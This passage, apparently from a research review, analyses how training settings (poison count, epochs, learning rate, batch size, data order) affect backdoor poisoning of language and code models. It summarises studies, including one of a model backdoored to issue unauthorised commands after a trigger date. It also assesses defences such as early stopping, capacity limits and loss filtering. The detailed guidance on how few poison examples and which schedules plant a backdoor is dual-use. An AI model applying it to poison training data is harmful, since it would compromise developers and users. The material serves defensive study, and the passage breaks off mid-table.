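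No single limit on epochs would have prevented the attacks in all these experiments. With five poison examples, stopping after three epochs would have kept the ASR of CodeT5 and PLBART near zero, but with 500, even one epoch was too many. Larger models learned the James Bond poison in fewer iterations, so a limit tested on a small model could fail on a larger one. Cutting the training of CodeT5+ from ten epochs to four would have raised the ASR of the fixed trigger from about 25% to over 90%.

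Attackers can also adapt to fewer epochs by inserting more poison examples. If the effect depends only on the total number of exposures, which none of these experiments establishes, 500 examples over two epochs would be as effective as 100 over ten. Wan and colleagues assume that an attacker can insert between 50 and 500, so 500 is just within reach.

Repeating poison examples is easier than writing new ones. In another experiment, Wallace and colleagues poisoned a German-to-English translation model so that it would translate the German for "iced coffee" as "hot coffee". Their concealed poison began to work only with more than 50 examples. When they repeated the poison in the dataset to reach 150 examples, the attack success rate (ASR) rose to over 40%. Repeated copies act like extra epochs on the poison alone, and the developer can't remove them by training for less time. Deleting duplicates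 before training would remove exact copies but not paraphrases.

A developer who lacks a stopping criterion could plant harmless poison with a known trigger, measure its ASR after each epoch and stop before it rises. None of these studies tried this. It would work only if the model learned this decoy at least as quickly as the attacker's poison, and the speed varies with the trigger. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, fixed triggers reached the highest ASR at the same poison rate, followed by template triggers and then model-written comments, so an easily learned decoy would give the earliest warning.

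## Learning rate and the number of poison examples needed in one epoch

In their one-epoch fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues never repeated a poison example, so repetition can't explain a successful attack. Increasing the clean data a hundredfold hardly changed the number of poison examples an attack needed, but changing the learning rate increased that number severalfold.

### Poison count and the amount of clean data

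In the Llama experiment, the ASR rose with the number of poison examples in nearly the same way at every dataset size. Souly and colleagues tested one poisoned model, chosen at random, more closely. It had trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poison. It complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all of those that didn't. Its near-trigger accuracy was 93%.

Souly and colleagues always included as many refusals as poison examples, so half of the harmful questions in each training set carried the trigger however much clean data they added. They diluted the poison with ordinary instructions, which don't contradict it, rather than with extra refusals, which would teach the model the opposite response to the same kind of question. A real developer's safety data might contain thousands of refusals alongside an attacker's 50 examples, and these experiments don't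 test whether 50 would still be enough.

Souly and colleagues planted the English-to-German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, with clean data drawn from 125,000 English questions and answers. GPT-3.5-turbo itself translated the answers for the poison examples, so that the German would resemble what the model already writes. Training again lasted one epoch, with a batch size of 1. The ASR passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poison examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That range is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. The evidence is weakest for the largest dataset, where cost limited the researchers to a single run for most poison counts.

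In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) used a different kind of backdoor to test whether success depends on the number of poison examples or the poison rate. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to issue an unauthorised command to other software once the date in its instructions reached a certain year. Over 161 runs, they varied the number of poison examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean examples from 795 to 3,181, and they counted the backdoor as installed if the ASR reached 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poison examples installed it, even when poison made up almost half of the training set, and success became common from about 1,000. They found no steady trend in success by poison rate.

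This supports Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poison examples matters more than their share of the data, although the clean data varied only fourfold. The number needed is far higher than in the Llama runs, and the training schedule doesn't explain why. Pallakonda and colleagues trained for two epochs with a batch size of 32 and a learning rate that started near 0.0002 and then decayed. Their 750 poison examples therefore gave 1,500 exposures at up to four times the learning rate of the Llama runs, where tens of exposures were enough. The rates may not be comparable, because Pallakonda and colleagues used LoRA. So the number of poison examples needed may stay nearly constant as clean data grows and still differ more than tenfold between one backdoor and another. I suspect the trigger is the reason, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the other differences.

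Each poison conversation had a matching clean conversation with an earlier year and no unauthorised command, so the model had to learn the trigger from a single number in its instructions. A trigger of three Latin-sounding words is probably easier to learn.

Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed. Four runs with the same amounts of data finished with training losses within 0.007 of each other, but their ASRs ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A threshold estimated from two or three runs per point, like the one for GPT-3.5-turbo, could therefore be quite inaccurate.

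The share of poison did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When poison examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 models with an installed backdoor misbehaved on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. When poison examples were the majority, only 7 of 27 did. Poison examples never outnumbered clean ones in Souly and colleagues' Llama runs, because every poison example came with a refusal.

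### Fewer poison examples at a higher learning rate

OpenAI's fine-tuning service lets customers scale the learning rate with a multiplier. Souly and colleagues varied it between 1 and 16 on the German backdoor, using 1,000 training examples, of which up to 180 were poison. The attack needed 20 poison examples to exceed an ASR of 80% at a multiplier of 16, and 90 at a multiplier of 1.

A learning rate 16 times higher therefore saved the attacker a factor of 4.5 in poison examples. If the number needed follows a power of the learning rate, then

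poison examples needed ∝ (learning rate)^(−k), with k = ln(90 ÷ 20) ÷ ln(16) ≈ 0.54

which is close to a square root (k = 0.5). Two points always fit a power law, so this doesn't show that the relation is one. Souly and colleagues also tried poison counts only in steps of ten. The true thresholds could be anywhere from 10 to 20 and from 80 to 90, which puts k between 0.5 and 0.8 before allowing for differences between runs. One rough check is available from their dataset-size runs, which used a multiplier of 2. The formula predicts about 62 poison examples there, and the runs needed 50 to 90.

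If the effect of poison were proportional to learning rate times exposures, k would be 1. An attack that needed 20 examples at a multiplier of 16 would then have needed 320 at a multiplier of 1, but it needed only 90. Part of each large step may be wasted, for instance because it overshoots or because equally large steps on clean examples undo some of it. Souly and colleagues didn't investigate this.

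If the square-root relation holds more widely, halving the learning rate raises the number of poison examples an attacker needs by about 45%, and cutting the rate to a tenth multiplies that number by about 3.5. An attacker who can insert a few hundred examples could meet either requirement. Lowering the learning rate can still look like a strong defence when the number of poison examples is fixed, as it did in Wan and colleagues' experiments.

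Souly and colleagues saw the same trend on Llama, with 10,000 training examples and several constant learning rates. They could reach a high ASR at a range of rates, but needed more poison at lower ones. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) varied poison rate, learning rate and epochs together on two open models. Harm rose with all three, though the attacks they compared were indistinguishable at the extremes.

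The pretraining results were less clear. Souly and colleagues continued training three published intermediate checkpoints of Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model, on batches made up entirely of poison examples. At the same low learning rate, all three reached a high ASR after four batches, although one had already been trained on four times as much clean data as another. When each checkpoint used its original learning rate, the number of batches was roughly the same, but the results were noisier at the earliest checkpoint, which had the highest rate. Because each batch held 1,024 examples, counting in batches would reveal only a large difference in the number of examples needed.

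### Learning-rate decay and the position of the poison

Souly and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with a learning rate that fell linearly from 0.00005. When they mixed the poison randomly into the clean data, the results were similar to those at a constant rate. The square-root relation would predict roughly this. A linear fall to zero halves the average learning rate, which would raise a requirement of 30 poison examples to about 44, a small change compared with the range of counts they tested.

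They then put all the poison, with its matching refusals, at the beginning or the end of the run.

| Position of the poison | Constant learning rate | Linearly falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed throughout | Effective | Similar |
| All at the beginning | Mostly ineffective | Mostly ineffective |
| All at the end | Effective with 100 or more poison examples, ineffective with 20 | Ineffective |

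Poison at the start of a run works poorly because the clean training that follows weakens the backdoor. If the learning rate falls during the run, the model trains on poison at the end when it has almost stopped changing. Suppose a run has 10,000 examples, the learning rate falls linearly to zero, and the last 200 examples are 100 poison examples and 100 refusals. The learning rate over those 200 examples, the final 2% of the run, averages 1% of its starting value. If the same poison were mixed throughout the run, the average would be 50%.

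Oddly, 20 poison examples at a constant learning rate left some of the backdoor in place after all the clean training when they came first, but never produced a backdoor when they came last. Souly and colleagues infer that the ordinary fine-tuning had made the poison harder to learn. Consistent with this, fewer poison examples were needed at the end when there were 1,000 training examples instead of 10,000, but they say they have no good explanation for the effect. So the amount of clean data can matter when all of it comes before the poison. Their conclusion about dataset size is safest for shuffled data, which is also the most plausible case for an attacker who can't control the order.

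### How many gradient steps contain poison

The suggestion that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poison comes from Souly and colleagues' experiments on the German backdoor in Pythia. They varied how much poison each poisoned batch contained (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often a poisoned batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth step).

The number of poison examples needed depended little on how often poisoned batches appeared, but it rose with the density of poison in those batches. With a batch size of 1,024, about 1,000 poison examples are spread over ten batches at a density of 10% but only two at 50%, so at the higher density the model takes far fewer steps on the same poison. Putting several times as much poison in each batch reduced the number of steps needed by only a few. Optimisers such as Adam could produce this pattern, since they rescale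 the gradient and so limit how much larger an update becomes when more of the batch is poisoned.

The poisoned steps don't seem to need to be consecutive. With a batch size of 1 and 90 poison examples, the GPT-3.5-turbo runs had a poisoned step about every 11 steps on the smallest dataset and about every 1,100 on the largest. The attack needed a similar number of poison examples on both.

In Wang and colleagues' experiment on code models, the ASR collapsed as the batch size rose from 1 to 32. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025), which reports the same result, attributes it to small batches giving more updates on poison and diluting each one less. But with 10 poison examples among 10,000, the chance that any two land in the same batch during an epoch is only about 13%, even at a batch size of 32. The model therefore takes about ten steps on poison per epoch at every batch size in the experiment.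 The number of poisoned steps can't explain the collapse, so the result doesn't support the hypothesis. At a batch size of 32, each poison example supplies one thirty-second of the average gradient instead of all of it, and the model takes far fewer steps overall.

The two experiments are compatible if extra poison in a batch has diminishing returns. Going from one poison example in a batch of 32 to a batch of pure poison helps the attack a lot, while going from 100 to 500 poison examples in a batch of 1,024 helps little. Souly and colleagues expect the density effect to be absent from realistic attacks, where few batches would contain many poison examples. For those attacks, the batch size and the learning rate probably matter more than the spacing of the poison.

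### A formula for attack success and what it leaves out

To summarise their Llama results, Souly and colleagues used *symbolic regression*, in which a program searches for equations built from a few operations, such as multiplication, powers and logarithms, that fit the data. They required an average error below 0.01 and took the simplest equation that included all the variables. The result was

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−(0.86^β))

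where n is the number of training examples and β is the poison count. With β = 20, 0.86^20 is about 0.049. For n = 10,000, raising 10,000 to the power −0.049 gives about 0.64, and multiplying by 0.86 gives an ASR of 55%. The table shows the formula's values for other cases.

| Poison count | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 11% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 55% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 78% | 76% |
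| 50 | 86% | 86% | 85% |

The amount of clean data matters when there are few poison examples but hardly at all when there are 50. Each additional poison example multiplies the exponent by 0.86, so the exponent soon approaches zero and n raised to that power approaches 1, whatever n is. Reaching an ASR of 80% takes about 30 poison examples with 1,000 training examples, 32 with 10,000 and 34 with 100,000. A hundredfold increase in data therefore requires about four more poison examples, while lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 on GPT-3.5-turbo required 70 more.

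The formula doesn't include learning rate or number of epochs because it describes runs that shared one schedule. The 32 examples are the number needed in one epoch at a learning rate of 0.00005 and a batch size of 32. If the square-root relation from GPT-3.5-turbo also held for Llama, halving the learning rate would raise the number needed to about 47. Tripling the poison count in the formula to represent a three-epoch run would assume that a repeated example affects the model as much as a new one.

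Even for the runs it describes, the formula is only approximate. Its predicted ASR never exceeds 86%, but the model that Souly and colleagues picked for closer testing had an ASR of 96%. Their formula for the German backdoor, (2 ÷ n)^(0.9^β), reaches 80% at 32 to 37 poison examples, while the experiments needed 50 to 90. Rounding could explain that gap, because if 0.9 was rounded from 0.94, the formula gives 54 to 63.

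Souly and colleagues warn that many different equations fit about equally well over the range they tested, and that adding or removing a few data points, or allowing the program different operations, can change which one it finds. They therefore call the results trends rather than laws. Using the formula to predict what would happen with ten million training examples would be unwise, although the table suggests why they expect the answer to change slowly.

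### Two theories from September 2026

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) offer a theoretical explanation for the near-constant number of poison examples needed. They analyse a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts those points by a distance α in a fixed direction (the trigger) and gives them the wrong label. Seddik and Seddik calculate how strong the trigger must be to reach a given ASR as π shrinks.

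How much stronger the trigger must be when there is less poison depends on whether the neuron can adapt its internal features to the data. If it can't, the attacker has to keep π × α² constant, where π is the fraction of poisoned examples and α is the trigger's strength, so with a hundredth of the poison the trigger must be ten times stronger. If it can, the attacker has to keep π × α⁴ constant, and the trigger only needs to be about three times stronger. Clean accuracy barely changes in either case. Seddik and Seddik checked both relations on synthetic data and three sets of small images, with poison fractions from 1% to 36%.

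Seddik and Seddik present this as a mechanism for the finding that the poison count doesn't grow with the training data. It explains why rare poison might work better than older theories suggest, but it doesn't imply a constant count. If α is fixed, the formula also fixes π, so a training set 100 times larger would need 100 times as many poison examples. The count could stay constant only if the trigger became stronger as the dataset grew, but Souly and colleagues used the same trigger phrase at every dataset size, and in the Llama experiment the model stayed the same too.

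The reason may be that the theory leaves out the training schedule. It assumes that the neuron reaches the exact minimum of its average loss, and that minimum depends only on the proportions of clean and poison data. A language model trained for one epoch stops well short of such a minimum, so the number of times poison examples have updated its weights can matter in a way the theory can't represent.

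Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, ask a different question: how much does poison in the pretraining data damage a model's performance on clean text? They trained pairs of models, one poisoned and one clean, with the same architecture and schedule. The relative increase in perplexity followed

increase ≈ C × ε^a

where ε is the poison rate and the exponent a was not a whole number. Both C and a changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues measured no attack success rate and used higher poison rates than backdoor studies do, so their results neither confirm nor refute a constant count.

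Part of Halder and colleagues' theory does suggest how one might arise. In a simplified model where each training example affects a single coordinate, clean data dilutes the poison when it is plentiful on every coordinate. When each coordinate has only a few clean examples, a single poison example can dominate the coordinate it affects, and lowering the poison rate only makes this happen less often. A trigger phrase that never appears in clean text resembles a coordinate with no clean examples, and adding more clean text elsewhere wouldn't dilute it. Halder and colleagues don't make this comparison, and their calculation concerns clean performance rather than a backdoor.

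If the poison count stays at 250 while the corpus grows a hundredfold, ε falls by a factor of 100. Under Halder and colleagues' power law, with an exponent of 1 and the same C, the damage to clean performance would fall by the same factor, making the poison harder to notice from perplexity. This estimate is rough, because C rose with model size in their runs and they warn that the law may not hold at very small poison rates.

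## Memorising poison examples, learning the trigger, and overtraining

A model that trains on the same poison examples for ten epochs may memorise them and give the planted answer to those particular texts. It may learn the trigger and show the planted behaviour on new inputs that contain it. Or it may overtrain, so that further passes no longer improve its performance on held-out clean data. Papers on poisoning often confuse these outcomes, for instance by calling the epochs in which a backdoor forms an overfitting stage. But an attacker gets a usable backdoor only if the model learns the trigger, and a developer who tracks clean accuracy would notice only overtraining.

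### How each occurs without the others

*Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) cites an older result that networks can fit randomly assigned labels. Such labels follow no rule, so the network can only have memorised the examples. Models may memorise poison examples in a similar way. In their experiment with useless output, Wan and colleagues put 756 poison examples into two training tasks. On unseen tasks, the trigger then lowered the model's scores by 10.6 points, against 8.1 for an unpoisoned model. When they spread 756 examples over 36 tasks, the drop was 43 to 46 points. They didn't measure how well the model had learned the poison within the two tasks, but it clearly hadn't learned a trigger that worked on other tasks.

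A model can also learn a trigger without any example to recite. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept only replies that were plain lists of numbers. They mixed 5,000 of these with 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the German instruction, and trained a fresh copy on the mixture. The copy answered 72.0% of ordinary questions in German if they mentioned Michael, and none if they didn't. No training example contained a German word, so the German can't have come from recalling one. (The lists apparently carry faint statistical traces of the model that wrote them, an effect known as subliminal learning.)

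Memorising doesn't require overtraining either. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) examined models at the epoch with the lowest test loss, before any overtraining. By then the models had memorised nearly all the training strings from a language whose strings are hard to predict, and a sizable share from a more regular language. Overtraining can also happen on clean data.

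The ten-epoch James Bond runs look overtrained, but nobody has shown that they were. Validation accuracy was higher after ten epochs than after two. It may have peaked before the tenth, but Wan and colleagues don't describe any decline.

### Why a rare pattern takes longer to fit

To work out which poison examples would be most effective, Wan and colleagues approximated the language model with a simple classifier. It counts how often each word or phrase occurs in a text, multiplies each count by a weight and adds up the results to get a score s. The probability of the label "positive" is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s)). If a text containing the trigger has the label "positive", the gradient for the trigger's weight is

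gradient = −x ÷ (1 + e^s)

where x is the number of times the trigger appears. If the classifier thinks the text is clearly negative, with s = −3, each mention of the trigger pushes the weight up by 0.95 (times the learning rate). If it already thinks the text is positive, with s = 3, the push is 0.05. A hostile remark about James Bond with a positive label therefore has a high loss and a strong effect each time the model trains on it.

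But there are few such examples. Suppose a dataset has 4,900 clean examples and 100 poison ones, and the push from each example is 1 minus the probability the model gives to its label in the training data. If that probability starts at 0.5 for every example, the clean examples contribute 2,450 per epoch and the poison 50, about 2% of the total. Once the model has learned the ordinary task, it might give probability 0.98 to the clean labels and 0.02 to the wrong labels on the poison. Each group then contributes 98. By this rough count, the poison has little influence until the model has nearly fit the clean data, and fitting the poison takes either more passes or larger steps.

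A small group of poison examples can have an effect sooner than its share of the training data suggests, because all of them push the trigger towards the same behaviour, while clean examples push the weights in many different directions. A model's representation of a rare word can also change quickly. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) tracked these representations, which are lists of numbers called embeddings. The embeddings of common words settled earlier in the run, but those of rare words moved more at each occurrence and settled after fewer exposures. A model could therefore learn a rare trigger late in training but from few exposures, which would fit the one-epoch results of Souly and colleagues.

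### Moderate-fitting

Zhu and colleagues based a defence on this order of learning. They describe a model fine-tuned on poisoned data as going through a moderate-fitting stage, when it mainly learns its ordinary task, and then an overfitting stage, when it also learns the trigger. They tried to end training between the two stages by reducing the number of epochs, the learning rate or the model's capacity (how freely its weights can change).

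They fine-tuned RoBERTa on film reviews, news stories and hate speech. To limit capacity, they froze the model and trained a small set of added weights, all generated from one short list of numbers whose length is the bottleneck dimension. One of their attacks used meaningless words such as "cf" as triggers. On film reviews, cutting the bottleneck dimension from 32 to 4 lowered the ASR of this attack from 97.15% to 8.11%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.51% to 93.68%.

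They also tested the number of epochs and the learning rate against an attack whose trigger is a whole fixed sentence. The table pairs runs that have the same product of epochs and learning rate.

| Epochs | Learning rate | Epochs × learning rate | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.000005 | 0.00005 | 99.9% | 94.9% |
| 2 | 0.000005 | 0.00001 | 87.0% | 93.0% |
| 10 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 94.1% | 93.0% |
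| 1 | 0.000005 | 0.000005 | 35.2% | 90.8% |
| 10 | 0.0000005 | 0.000005 | 60.8% | 91.6% |

Zhu and colleagues expected a larger learning rate with fewer epochs to be roughly equivalent to a smaller one with more. This was about right for clean accuracy, but the attack success rate was 7 points higher in the ten-epoch run of the first pair and 26 points higher in the second. Wan and colleagues' two weakened runs differed in the same direction. If this holds up, a developer willing to lose a point or two of accuracy should cut epochs rather than the learning rate. The evidence is thin, since the paper gives no error bars.

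"Overfitting stage" is a misleading name for what the table shows. Clean accuracy on held-out reviews rose by four points between one epoch and ten, while the backdoor formed. Five more epochs lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 points, too little to count as overtraining, and by then the ASR was already near 100%.

A more recent single-author preprint, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026), supports the idea that capacity matters. Lelle trained Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters to label prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack a chatbot. The 25 poison examples were hijacking attempts labeled as harmless, each preceded by a phrase citing an internet standard, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". Lelle trained with LoRA, whose rank limits how complex the change to the weights can be. The average ASR was 52.8% at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32, while clean accuracy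 was between 95% and 97% at every rank. Rank 8 is far less restrictive than the smallest bottlenecks Zhu and colleagues used, which may be why the attack still worked about half the time. Zhu and colleagues also found that ordinary LoRA did not defend well.

The remedies also failed in some of Zhu and colleagues' own tests. One attack rewrote each poison example to follow a particular grammatical structure. On news stories, neither fewer epochs nor a lower learning rate reduced its ASR much, possibly because the rewriting changed those texts so heavily that the trigger was easy to learn.

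The defence can also reduce accuracy when no attacker is present. Zhu and colleagues mixed 464 news stories into 6,920 film reviews and trained RoBERTa on both tasks. Cutting the epochs from ten to one lowered accuracy on reviews from 94.95% to 93.68%, and on news from 92.79% to 83.92%. Reducing the learning rate to a tenth lowered accuracy by 2 points on reviews and 24 on news. The model learned the news task late because it had few examples, as it would a trigger. Stopping early to avoid backdoors therefore also weakens some rare skills that the developer deliberately included in the data, and an overall accuracy score may hide the loss.

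### Backdoors that models learn first

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, reported the opposite order in image classifiers. For each of nine attacks, they trained a network on 50,000 small images, 10% of them poisoned. In the first few epochs, the loss on poison examples always fell much faster than the loss on clean ones, and for six attacks it was almost zero after two epochs. Poison loss fell faster for stronger attacks. They argue that poison loss will unavoidably fall faster than clean loss, because an attacker needs a trigger that is easy to learn, whereas any clean dataset contains some hard examples.

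Li and colleagues' defence flags the examples with the lowest loss early in training as suspected poison, while the filter that Wan and colleagues tried deletes those with the highest loss. If developers are wrong about whether the model learns poison before or after clean data, the filter they choose will mostly pick out clean data.

Some of the difference between Li and colleagues' network and Tk-Instruct comes from the amount of poison. In two epochs, the network trained on poison examples 10,000 times and Tk-Instruct 200 times. Li and colleagues also found that the loss on one attack's poison fell faster at a poisoning rate of 10% than at 1%. Wang and colleagues' code models learned 500 poison examples within an epoch but took more than three epochs to learn five.

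The kind of trigger matters too. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned an image network on pictures with a faint pattern blended across the whole image, and neither fewer epochs nor a lower learning rate prevented the backdoor. With a small patch as the trigger and a low learning rate, the network learned the ordinary task before the backdoor. But Li and colleagues' network learned several triggers almost at once, including small patches, so the kind of trigger alone can't explain the disagreement.

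Zhu and colleagues suggest that the starting weights explain the difference between their results and those of Li and colleagues. Their image network had already trained on a large collection of photographs, so it could extract ordinary features and had less left to learn about the clean task. Li and colleagues' network started from scratch and had to learn those features at the same time as the patch. This explanation is plausible, but Zhu and colleagues also used a different network and a learning rate of 0.0005, against 0.1 for Li and colleagues. A comparison that changed only the starting weights would test the explanation properly.

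The 2024 paper *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space* reports that BERT, which is pretrained, converged on the backdoor significantly faster than on the ordinary task when fine-tuned on poisoned film reviews. It attributes this to networks learning low-frequency functions first, meaning functions whose output changes little from one input to the next. "Answer positive whenever the trigger is present" is such a function, since it gives the same answer for thousands of different reviews. The error on the backdoor fluctuated at first and only then dropped sharply, so a model can start learning a backdoor late and still converge on it faster once it starts.

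Part of the dispute may also come from how researchers measure learning. Li and colleagues compared training losses, while Zhu and colleagues and Wan and colleagues compared clean accuracy with ASR on held-out inputs. A pretrained model can classify 90% of reviews correctly within an epoch while its average loss remains well above zero because of the hardest reviews. Such a model learned the task early as measured by accuracy, even though its loss on the reviews is still falling after it has learned the poison examples, which are all easy. Plotting both measures for the same run would show how much of the disagreement remains.

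Post-training starts from pretrained weights and usually uses a low learning rate, and an attacker would normally supply a small share of the data. Late learning therefore seems the better default assumption, but a few hundred poison examples or an unusually easy trigger could make it wrong.

### When repeating the poison does not teach the trigger

All of this assumes that a model will eventually learn the trigger if it trains on the poison often enough, which was often false in Clarke and colleagues' experiments. Qwen3-8B never answered in German after training on the 5,000 poisoned number lists alone, either for ten epochs or for as many steps as the largest mixture had taken (about 210 epochs). With twenty times as many distinct poison examples and no clean data, the rate of German answers reached at most 4.0%. The mixtures produced more German answers because of the added clean lists,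 not the extra steps.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, so the German could belong to either. Training favours whichever explanation needs the smaller change to the weights, and that is the task, because it fills the whole prompt while the name is one word. Clean lists contain the task without the German, which leaves only the name to explain it. The share of the behaviour that transfers to ordinary questions mentioning Michael is

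L = 1 ÷ (1 + c ÷ n_p + c ÷ (a + q × n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poison and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that matches the poison. The constants a and c stand for the resistance to changing the task's weight and the trigger's weight. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poison examples alone give L = 3%, and multiplying them by 21 leaves it at 3%. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises it to 76%. The closeness to the observed 72.0% means little, since Clarke and colleagues chose the constants for illustration.

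The model can't explain why Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller language model from Google, learned the German trigger from about 50,000 poison examples with no clean data. The optimiser also mattered. When trained with plain gradient steps instead of AdamW (a version of Adam), Gemma never answered Michael in German.

The effect also occurs outside subliminal learning. In a small image experiment, Clarke and colleagues added a white patch to 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and labeled them 7. The network then read almost all new patched digits from 0 to 4 as 7, but only 9.8% of patched digits 5, 6, 8 and 9. Adding 9,000 unpatched digits from 0 to 4 with correct labels raised that figure to 60.5%, although every run took the same number of training steps. Testing only patched digits from 0 to 4 would have given an ASR near 100% both times.

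Most poisoning experiments already include some contrast of this kind, such as Souly and colleagues' refusals without the trigger. Where an experiment lacks it, adding epochs may raise the ASR less than adding clean examples of the same task would. A large post-training set is more likely to contain such examples by chance, so a test on the poison alone could understate the danger. But the clean data has to be similar. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the German disappeared.

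### Repetition, model size and verbatim memorisation

Research on whether language models can recite their training data measures memorising more directly. A common criterion counts a passage as memorised if the model, given the passage's first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), reproduces the next 32 exactly. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) uses this criterion but questions whether one so strict is robust. The criterion also suits poison badly, because many poison answers are a single word. For those, a low loss on the poison example is the better sign of recall.

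*FictionalQA* (2025) reviews earlier work and concludes that repeating a passage reliably makes it easier to extract, and that larger models memorise more and need fewer repeats. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) compared Llama models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters trained under the same conditions. The smaller model memorised less but also did worse on other tasks, so shrinking a model to prevent memorising also makes it less capable.

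Model size has a similar effect on triggers in some experiments. With five poison examples, Lelle got an ASR of 0% on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 58% on a 7-billion-parameter model. The smaller model needed about 25 poison examples to reach 100%. Its training ran for at most 200 steps of 16 examples each, or between five and six epochs, so 25 poison examples meant roughly 140 exposures.

Batch size seems to affect verbatim memorisation and backdoors differently. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) pretrained 1-billion-parameter models and found that larger batches increased verbatim memorisation, most of all for sequences the model saw more than 32 times. In Wang and colleagues' code models, larger batches made the backdoor collapse. The settings are very different, since the first study pretrained on heavily repeated text and the second fine-tuned on ten poison examples. Still, the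 contrast is a reason not to predict ASR from findings about verbatim memorisation.

Repetition also does not always lead to recall. *Apertus* (2025), which describes a family of open models, reports that neither the 8-billion-parameter model nor the 70-billion-parameter one could recite book passages inserted into the pretraining data up to 128 times. Both were trained with Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the loss so that the model never learns a passage as an unbroken sequence. Goldfish loss may not stop a backdoor, since a model can learn to associate a trigger with a behaviour from only part of each poison example.

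### Telling recall from a learned trigger

The basic test of whether a model has learned the trigger, rather than memorised the poison examples, is to insert the trigger into inputs the model hasn't trained on. The result depends a good deal on how new those inputs are, as the two-task and handwritten-digit experiments show. Researchers should report ASR separately for new examples of the poisoned tasks and for tasks without poison. A large gap means the model has learned something narrower than "do this whenever the trigger appears".

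Testing a poisoned model on phrases similar to its trigger shows which part of the trigger it has learned. Lelle tried 42 different phrases in front of the hijacking prompts. A model trained on one RFC citation responded to citations of any RFC 96% of the time, but to citations of other standards in the same format only 17% of the time, so it had learned the token "RFC" rather than the format or the specific document. A small Llama model trained on the same poison instead responded to almost any phrase that began with "per". When the trigger was a sentence about an administrator's override, the model learned a combination of several words, and no other type of phrase set off the hijacking. Testing only the exact phrase from training would miss these differences. According to *Lilith* (2026), a study of backdoors that respond to triggers absent from the training data, most reported success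 rates measure only that exact phrase.

Comparing the loss on the poison examples with the ASR on new inputs separates several cases.

| Loss on the poison examples | ASR on new inputs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The model has not yet fitted the poison |
| Low | Low | The model has memorised the examples, or learned a narrower rule than the test requires |
| Low | High | The model has learned the trigger |
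| High | High | The model has learned the trigger from some of the poison, or the ASR includes ordinary errors |

Wan and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of poison loss and ASR. After two epochs, half of the poison was among the 6.3% of training examples with the highest loss. After six epochs, half of it was among the top 53.2%, so a typical poison example had no higher loss than a typical clean one. The loss fell as the ASR rose, which suggests that the model was learning the trigger and not only memorising the 100 poison texts. If the ASR had stayed low while the loss fell, memorising would be the better explanation. The same comparison is useful when an ASR drops late in training, as it did for CodeT5+.

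Changing the poison examples gives a sharper test. Researchers can delete the trigger from each example and see whether the model still gives the planted answer. If it calls a hostile remark "positive" after they remove James Bond's name, it has memorised the remark. They can also paraphrase each example and keep the trigger. A model that has learned the trigger should give the planted answer about as often for the paraphrase as for the original, while one that relies on recall should give it much less often for the paraphrase. The prompt should include the beginning of the original text, because the fill-in-the-middle study found recall strongest near the start of repeated excerpts.

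None of these tests detects overtraining, which shows up only in accuracy or loss on held-out clean data.

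## How training intensity changes the results of defences

Any test of a defence against backdoors involves two training schedules, one for planting the backdoor and one for the defence. The defence's schedule might set how long a developer trains a model before using it to look for suspicious examples, or the learning rate at which they fine-tune a downloaded model on clean data. A defence may fail because the attacker used unusually intensive training to plant the backdoor, or because the researchers applied the defence too gently. It may also succeed only because the backdoor was weak.

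Yan and colleagues use the term *training intensity* for how closely a model fits its poisoned data, which they treat as depending mainly on the poison rate, the learning rate and the number of epochs. Early stopping and moderate-fitting lower this intensity directly. Other defences filter the data, detect a poisoned model or retrain it on clean data. These don't lower the intensity directly, so their results depend on how the defender's training schedule compares with the attacker's.

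### Filtering out high-loss examples

Wan and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Tk-Instruct for two epochs on data that included 100 dirty-label poison examples. They then computed the model's loss on every training example and deleted the examples with the highest loss. Mislabeled examples should have high loss, because a model that has begun to learn the task gives wrong labels low probability.

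How well this worked depended on which version of the model computed the losses. The last two columns below assume 5,000 training examples.

| Model used to compute the loss | Data deleted to remove half the poison | Examples deleted | Poison among the deleted examples |
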